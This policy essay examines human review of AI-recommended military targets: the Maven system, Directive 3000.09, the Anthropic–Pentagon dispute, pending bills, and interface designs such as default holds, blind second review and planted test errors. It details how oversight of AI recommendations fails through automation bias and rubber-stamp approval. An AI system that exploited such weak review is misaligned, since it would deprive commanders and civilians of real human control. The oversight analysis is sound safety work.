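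David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that the plan would have worked in a big war. He told the magazine that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents was unlikely to be useful against a country like China, where the pace and scale would be quite different. His objection is stronger for checks made during the fighting than for work done beforehand, such as keeping the no-strike list up to date. That preparation matters more when a force expects to attack thousands of places quickly. The cuts probably reduced the scrutiny that targets get, but the effect can't be quantified because there is no good measurement of how many lives the plan saved in the short time it was fully staffed.

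The office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, the month the war with Iran began, according to a government audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. ARI credits it with important safeguards on testing, interfaces, transparency and operator control, but criticizes it for never specifying what counts as judgment. An operator who glances at a recommendation before approving it may well comply with the directive.

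The directive applies to weapon systems, so a weapon that picks out radars by itself has to meet the directive's standards for human judgement. Planning software that recommends targets to people falls outside it, even if they accept nearly everything the software recommends. This includes a program that helps pick 1,000 buildings for a commander's approval.

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend the directive to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including software for target development and for choosing weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls that a "big change". He points out that conventional planning involves many people with different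 expertise, who check one another without being ordered to. A program may take the same factors into account, but its users can't easily find out how it weighed them.

William Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the Air Force, agrees that such systems need oversight from Congress. But he worries that as the software keeps improving, Congress may be slow to loosen restrictions that no longer make sense.

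### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, also involved the distinction between weapons and planning software. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

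Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon gave way. In February 2026, President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI, a competitor.

Crootof sees Anthropic's refusal as a contractor's warning that its product was not reliable enough for the job. She finds the warning credible because military contractors rarely criticize their own technology and seldom pay for its defects. But a military has good reason not to let a supplier decide during a war which lawful operations its software will support. The judges who ruled for the Pentagon had a related concern. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department thought the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government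 can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California found one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

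On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice the law requires (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request still appeared to be undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

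The outcome will matter a great deal to AI companies but will probably have much less effect on how long anyone looks at a target. Anthropic's two conditions did not restrict target selection. Claude could help staff work through a list of 1,000 buildings under either side's terms, as long as a person approved the strikes. A company could in principle demand a minimum review for each target but would have trouble enforcing it because the records that would reveal a breach are mostly secret.

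The Pentagon also does not depend on one supplier. Its chief digital and AI officer said in a June 2026 sworn declaration, quoted by Just Security, that a government version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, had contributed to Maven's work during the Iran war. Through that work, the military sent more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of about one target every three minutes.

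### Proposals in Congress and at the United Nations

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, and several would affect target selection. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. If those records included how long a reviewer had a target folder open and what the reviewer looked at, investigators could finally measure how much time reviewers used. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or unusual AI outputs to a person for extra review. That should help with cases the software marks as uncertain, but not with an old database entry that it classifies as certain.

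The Senate's version of the defence bill takes up many of these ideas. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and would require training in how to question and override a system and the collection of reports on failures. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". That wording fits a weapon in flight, but a system that recommends a list of targets isn't using force, so there is nothing to terminate. The harder task is identifying which entry on the list is wrong.

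Lawmakers also want the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In the House Armed Services Committee's draft, the section that would extend Directive 3000.09 comes directly after one on deploying AI models rapidly. The two chambers have to agree on a single text, and they can change or remove a safeguard in either version as they do so. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, follows those summer versions.

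None of the summer proposals dealt with the pace of operations. Just Security asks whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations on a tight schedule can exercise independent judgement at all. It adds that the US military tends to resist any restriction on pace or scale.

The same problem came up on 16 September 2026 at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, which is a body of the House of Representatives. Witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate*. Most of the Senate bills treat an approval requirement as their main safeguard.

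International talks have focused on weapons. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drawing up rules for autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Software that recommends targets to a human is not an autonomous weapon, so the rules will not cover it unless the drafters widen their scope.

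Governments that want international rules on such software could add it to these talks, open separate ones, or write general principles for all military AI. Adding it would use an existing process but might delay an agreement that took 13 years to begin. Separate talks could cover matters such as the age of databases but would start from nothing. General principles are the easiest to agree on, and so the least likely to change how analysts work when they are busy.

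### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack. The rule would apply by default to attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets, shells and missiles, and commanders could waive it when operations required.

Five seconds lies between the lower end of the range, about three seconds, and the upper end, about ten. The lower end comes from studies of drivers who take back control of a self-driving car. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a minimal picture of what is happening around them. Their understanding improves up to about seven seconds and then levels off. The upper end comes from research on identifying friend and foe in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

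This is fairly thin evidence for a law. A driver looking up at a real road has to recognise familiar things, while an officer at a console may be looking at a symbol that the software got wrong. The ten-second figure concerns stale information, not the time a person takes to think. ARI also cites the British Tornado shot down in 2003, and says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. If so, they fired despite having twelve times the proposed five-second minimum. ARI does not claim that five seconds would have prevented the shootdown. It presents the figure as a floor, and expects commanders to require more time where civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

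The rule would at least prevent the extreme case, in which an attack follows a recommendation before a person could have read it. Opponents will object that an enemy without such a rule could shoot first. ARI answers that existing air defence systems already leave their supervisors a few seconds, and that the exemptions cover weapons whose use can't be delayed.

A required minimum delay between a software recommendation and an attack would do almost nothing to ensure human review in target selection, where days can pass between the two anyway. If software recommends a group of sheds as a target on Monday and an aircraft bombs them on Wednesday, the force has complied with the rule even if nobody opened the target folder.

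Lawmakers could instead require at least five seconds for the review itself, but one person could then approve 720 targets an hour. The Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would have exceeded that minimum fourfold, and the rule would have allowed him to approve all 37,000 names in about 51 hours.

A rule for selection would have to limit how many targets each reviewer handles, and it could build on the 2016 instruction's batches of about 20 and ten working days. Congress or the Pentagon could make those figures binding for fixed targets, so that a commander who wanted to vet 1,000 buildings in two weeks would have to find enough analysts or shorten the list. The rule could also end the option to skip vetting when no deadline is near. Targets that are about to move or fire would need an exception, and commanders would be tempted to stretch it, as they already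 do with the label "time-sensitive". More time also wouldn't guarantee a careful review, because an analyst can leave a folder open for four hours and read it for two minutes.

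## Software design that helps or hinders review

Whether analysts use the time allotted to a target folder depends partly on their software. Software can't make a reviewer think, but its designers decide what the reviewer sees first, what the reviewer has to do before the approve button works, and what happens to the target if the reviewer does nothing. Researchers use the word *friction* for a step that deliberately slows the user down.

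Most research on friction and review screens comes from hospitals, welfare offices and online experiments, so applying it to target selection involves some guesswork.

### What the reviewer sees first

Suppose a program labels a group of sheds "rocket depot, 94%". An analyst who reads the label before looking at the pictures will probably look for rockets. The software could instead show only the pictures, ask the analyst what the sheds are, and reveal the label after recording the answer. Some radiologists already work this way with AI, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review of civilian systems by the European Data Protection Supervisor. The review suggests that delaying the AI's output can reduce automation bias.

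Having people answer before they see the program's answer gives limited protection. In experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who had done so still dropped their answer in most cases when a robot disagreed, though they could no longer see the picture. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke raise a different problem in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, a conceptual paper without an experiment. Because the person and the program analyse the case separately, the person has to make sense of the program's answer afterwards, when they are already anchored to their own.

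Even when the label is hidden, analysts know that each folder was nominated as a suspected target, so "military" is the safe guess. Staff could make it less safe by mixing in folders on ordinary warehouses and clinics that nobody has nominated. If these made up one folder in five, reviewers would have 25% more folders to read.

The source and date of each fact matter as much as the order. The label on the sheds may rest on a photograph, an intercepted call and a database entry, or on one database entry copied into three places. A screen can show each fact's source and date, and which facts share a source. The date has to be when somebody last observed the fact, not when it was last uploaded or revalidated. Too many dates would clutter the screen, and EDPS warns against overloading operators. One remedy is to put at the top the oldest fact that the classification depends on.

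At Minab, such a display might have led someone to ask why no recent evidence supported the military label. But it might have made no difference, because the Pentagon's software reportedly warned about old intelligence and senior officials went ahead anyway.

A screen can also present the case against a target. Holmberg and colleagues describe "evaluative AI", in which the program lists evidence for and against several hypotheses and recommends none of them. For the sheds, it might compare a rocket depot, a bakery and a school. Lorries at night fit the first two about equally well, which an analyst might overlook if the screen showed only the depot. A column headed "aid worker" might have helped the drone crew in Kabul in 2021. But if the program missed the playground, the column of contrary evidence will be empty, which can falsely reassure the analyst.

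Adding an explanation to a recommendation can make a reviewer's decisions worse. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for described patients. When the program's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. In targeting, "Fenced compound, lorries at night" is that kind of explanation, because it is easy to follow but proves very little.

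The number of actions the software offers also matters. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one. People left with one action decided faster, made better decisions and felt less responsible when the drone crashed. None of these measures differed significantly between having two, four or six actions.

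Accuracy rose almost automatically because the one remaining action was the right one in the nine scored rounds, so the experiment can't show how many people would have caught a wrong recommendation. But participants could always reject every action, and those with a single action did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call an option that cannot improve the outcome a "pseudo-choice". "Reject" could become a pseudo-choice for an analyst whose superior will send the folder straight back. Buttons such as "hold for a new picture" or "ask the owner of this record" would give an analyst with doubts a useful alternative.

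### Making approval take some work

Under a default hold, a proposed target stays off the strike list until someone clears it, even if the analyst is ill or has 200 other folders to review. Under the opposite default, a target moves forward unless someone objects, so targets are approved without review when there are too few staff.

The harm done by holding a target for review depends on the target. A depot can wait, and the evidence to settle a doubt may be quick to get. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the Maven teams had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. A launcher about to drive away would be lost, so the software needs a faster approval process for such targets. Commanders will be tempted to use that process for buildings too. A hold is also useless if a reviewer can release a batch of 300 targets with one click.

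Requiring a written reason makes the reviewer state the evidence, but the effect depends largely on whether approval or refusal needs one. EDPS mentions that organisations may ask operators to explain why they reject an output. In targeting, requiring reasons only for rejection would be a mistake, because a tired analyst could approve with a click but would have to write a paragraph to refuse. Refusing is often hard already. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and although advisers had the authority to overrule it, some local managers discouraged or forbade this.

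The software should require analysts to write a reason when they approve a target, but only to tick a listed doubt when they reject one. Writing 1,000 reasons at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. The more serious problem is that analysts will paste "confirmed by imagery" into every folder, or have a language model write something more convincing. The software could accept only reasons that link to an image or report newer than the last review. That would stop the pasting, but analysts could still read the new image carelessly.

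A second reviewer can either see the first verdict and confirm or challenge it (sequential review), or judge without seeing it (parallel review). The EDPS considers sequential review well suited to decisions that allow time for deliberation, and parallel review better at keeping the first judgement from influencing the second. For a fixed building, there is time for both, so two analysts can judge without seeing each other's verdicts and then discuss the folders on which they differ.

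The share of errors that blind review catches depends on how careful each reviewer is. If two reviewers miss errors independently of each other, they catch 36% together when each catches 20% alone, and 96% when each catches 80%. Two careless reviewers therefore find fewer than half as many errors as one careful reviewer, and take twice the hours.

Two analysts who can't see each other's verdicts may still not be independent, because both know which verdict their commander is hoping for. EDPS describes field experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who tended to put their company's interests before fairness and were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's. A second reviewer from another command, or from a civilian-harm team, would be less exposed to pressure from the commander.

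### Limiting how much arrives and how long it lasts

If 12 analysts can properly check 240 folders a day, software can cap daily releases at 240 and keep the rest in a visible queue. With two blind reviewers for each folder, the cap falls to 120. A cap works against the purpose of current systems. Steven Feldstein, the former US official, told O'Connor that commanders use them mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A commander will object that valid targets are waiting in the queue. Releasing the most important or most urgent ones first partly answers this objection. The commander could also raise the cap by shortening the check, so someone other than the commander should set the minimum time.

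Without a cap, reviewers have to improvise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked student tests that an AI had graded. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses, concentrating on borderline cases, or picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Analysts who picked the easy cases first would leave the most ambiguous sheds for later.

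A cap also has little effect if managers still reward volume. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, officials were supposed to review automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but targets for the number of notices led many to process them without proper review.

Some organisations check a sample instead. EDPS accepts this for high-volume decisions but points out that errors outside the sample go unnoticed.

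Putting expiry dates on target approvals adds comparatively little work. If every approval lapses after 90 days and the dates are spread out, a list of 1,000 targets produces about 11 rechecks a day, which take less than six hours at half an hour each. A 30-day limit produces about 33 a day, or about 17 hours of work, which two analysts can manage. The software can also set a separate limit for each fact, such as a long one for a building's coordinates and a short one for what happens inside it.

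The button that extends an approval is the weak point, because on the eve of a war, a commander with 400 lapsed target approvals will want to renew them all at once. Software that renews an approval only when an analyst attaches newer evidence would prevent bulk renewal without review, but it would also delay part of the attack.

### What a high approval rate can hide

A review log can record which pictures an analyst looked at, how long they took and what they decided. It adds almost no work for analysts, but they can inflate the recorded time by leaving folders open. Whether an analyst opened the original photographs is probably a better sign of a careful review than how long the folder stayed on the screen.

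The rate at which reviewers reject a program's recommendations is easy to collect but can be misread. An external audit cited by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean that officers deferred to the program, or that the program was usually right.

Suppose reviewers get 1,000 nominations, of which 50, or 5%, are wrong.

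| Reviewers | Wrong targets rejected | Valid targets rejected | Approval rate | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Catch 20% of errors | 10 | 0 | 99% | 40 |
| Catch 80% of errors | 40 | 0 | 96% | 10 |
| Catch every error | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Reject 50 at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95% | 47 or 48 |

On a target list that is 5% wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors leave a quarter as many wrong targets as those who catch 20%, yet their approval rates differ by only three percentage points. Reviewers who reject 5% of the folders at random have the same approval rate as perfect reviewers. In practice, nobody knows the true share of errors, so an approval rate of 96% could mean that reviewers caught 80% of the errors on a list that was 5% wrong, or 40% on a list that was 10% wrong.

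Planted errors can separate these cases. Airport security services already use the method, under the name Threat Image Projection. The software inserts a fictional threat, such as a weapon, into the X-ray picture of a bag, and tells the screener at once whether they caught it. Targeting staff could slip 40 folders with known errors among the 1,000 real ones:

> detection rate ≈ planted errors caught ÷ planted errors
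>
> real errors on the list ≈ real errors caught ÷ detection rate

If reviewers catch eight of the 40 planted errors, their detection rate is about 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. If they catch 32, it is about 80%, with a range of roughly 65% to 90%. Forty planted errors are therefore enough to tell careless reviewing from careful reviewing, but not to rank individual analysts. Planting errors is also the only one of these measures that lets a commander estimate how many real errors remain on the list. If the reviewers with the 20% rate also rejected ten real errors, the list probably started with about 50, which leaves about 40.

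An estimate of how often reviewers catch planted errors depends on how hard those errors are to spot. A football stadium labelled as a missile base would be too obvious and would make reviewers look better than they are. A better test would follow the Minab pattern, pairing an old military code with a newer picture that shows a sports field. Even then, the test would cover only mistakes that a reviewer could find from the target folder or by asking for more evidence.

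A planted test target that reviewers approve must never reach a pilot. The safest arrangement is to give it fictional coordinates and have the software remove it as soon as the analyst approves or rejects it, before any target list is passed on. Some analysts may mistake an unusual real folder for a test, but that does little harm if they reject it. The test folders would add 4% to the workload, but they might keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare.

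### One screen from detection to strike order

Maven covers every step from detection to strike order in one interface. Stanley calls it a "single-pane-of-glass", shared by everyone from the forward-deployed operator to the president. In his statement, he credits Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The statement also includes a count of more than 50,000 users, but not of the nominations reviewers rejected or the strikes that hit the wrong place.

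A single screen helps reviewers because it can show the no-strike list, the pictures and the reports on the sheds side by side, and nobody has to retype coordinates from one system into another. Moving data by hand adds delay and mistakes, so restoring separate systems would be a poor way to get reviewers to think more.

Combining targeting systems can remove a second person's chance to notice an error. When a target moved between separate systems, it also tended to move between people, and one of them might ask why a site listed as a rocket depot had a sports field. Many of those people were only copying data, so it is hard to know how often this happened. A shared screen also spreads mistakes, because the analyst, the lawyer and the general all see the same wrong entry.

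Designers can keep the shared map but prevent the account that approves a target from ordering the strike. They could also disable the order button until a second account has cleared the target folder. The screen should state clearly what each click will do. In 2003, an officer gave an order that led a Patriot battery to shoot down a US Navy F-18 because he did not realise that "ready" would make a launcher fire.

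Software can require analysts to review the evidence and still save time. If showing the data on a single screen saves an analyst 20 minutes per target folder, a compulsory ten-minute review still leaves a saving of ten minutes. Holmberg and colleagues accept high automation where a decision is urgent, so the compulsory review should apply when selecting a depot as a target, but not when defending a ship under missile attack.

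### What changed in Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike on the school, according to The Yeshiva World, which summarised Bloomberg's reporting in September 2026. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added open-source information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

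These changes address a gap in the review process. Experts told Albergotti that, in common practice, reviewers who noticed an anomaly would send the target for a computer comparison of satellite images. A reviewer who noticed nothing would not have requested the comparison, even though it was the tool most likely to raise suspicion. If Maven now looks for anomalies in every target, it can flag them for a person to resolve, which is much better than relying on the reviewer to notice them first. At Minab, the painted walls, the sports field and the school's website should all have triggered a flag.

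Maven still cannot correct the military's master databases. If it flags the school and an analyst takes it off this week's list, the database will still describe the site as a naval facility, and a planner who uses other software or builds a new list next year will start from the same mistake. The analyst's note from 2019 failed in much the same way.

Letting the software edit the master record would be risky. An enemy could easily protect a barracks by posting a fake online listing that leads the program to relabel it as a school, and mislabeling a school as a barracks could get people killed. It would be safer for Maven to send a correction request to the agency that owns the record and put the target on hold until the agency answers. Without the hold, the request could sit unread for years.

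Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, so each flag still needs a person to act on it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry about outdated intelligence. The military has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't compare the changes with the causes it found.

### AI as a checker

A program can compare old and new pictures of 1,000 buildings without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that some targeting experts want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

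If a checking program catches 80% of the 50 errors in the same 1,000 nominations but also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 valid targets, analysts receive 135 flags, of which 40 are real errors. At an hour each, the flagged targets take 135 hours to review, compared with 1,000 hours to give every folder the same attention. That saving is a strong argument for using the program. But the remaining 865 targets include ten errors, which are harder to find because the program has in effect cleared them.

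The example assumes that the checker has its own evidence. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that Maven took its wrong classification of the Minab school from a US database. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors come from outdated records and 20 from misread images. A checker that relies on the same records will find none of the 30. If it catches 16 of the other 20, 34 errors remain instead of ten. Reviewers may also become more confident because two systems agree.

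A bipartisan House bill from July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would prevent commanders from using one AI program to verify another's targets, but whether the second source is independent of the first matters more than whether it uses AI. The outdated entry on the school was in a database that relies heavily on manual input, so it would arguably count as a non-AI source. A commander could have looked up the building there, found it listed as a naval facility and complied with the bill. Having a different AI program analyze a new satellite image would have been a better check.

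Someone also has to work through the flags. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Ten people working ten-hour days could clear the 135 flags in a day and a half, while one person would need about two weeks. Such a team has other duties and might not handle these flags at all, but the difference shows why a checking program is a poor replacement for human reviewers. A force that has cut the staff who would resolve the flags will probably start ignoring them.

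### Review requirements in defence software contracts

Palantir's engineers can build a default hold or a review log only if someone asks for one, and the natural time to ask is when the Pentagon buys the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) traces a hypothetical AI programme through the planning steps of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. It finds good support for modular development and cybersecurity. But the controls on human oversight and data sources are scattered across supplementary documents and missing from the core guidance that purchasing offices follow, so each office has to work out for itself what to require.

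The study examined written rules, so some offices may do better in practice. But the Pentagon is in a hurry, which makes its offices unlikely to look for supplementary guidance. Stanley told Congress that his office had cut the time to award one type of contract from years to as little as 45 days. Maven is becoming a permanent programme with its own budget line. CSIS puts the 2027 request for Maven and a companion battle-management platform at $2.3 billion.

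Putting the requirements in a Pentagon directive would help, but a critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that a directive can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without Congress. The department can also amend its own contracts. A statute would last longer but be slower to update as the software changes.

A requirement for "human oversight" is hard to test, whatever its legal form, but the rate at which analysts detect errors can be measured. Before accepting a new version of its targeting software, the Pentagon could have two comparable groups of analysts review the same 1,000 folders, containing 40 planted errors, with one group using the old version and the other using the new one. Forty errors would reveal a large drop in detection but could miss a modest one, so a serious test would need several hundred. If the analysts using the new version worked twice as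 fast but caught half as many errors, the Pentagon could send the software back before anyone used it to choose a target.
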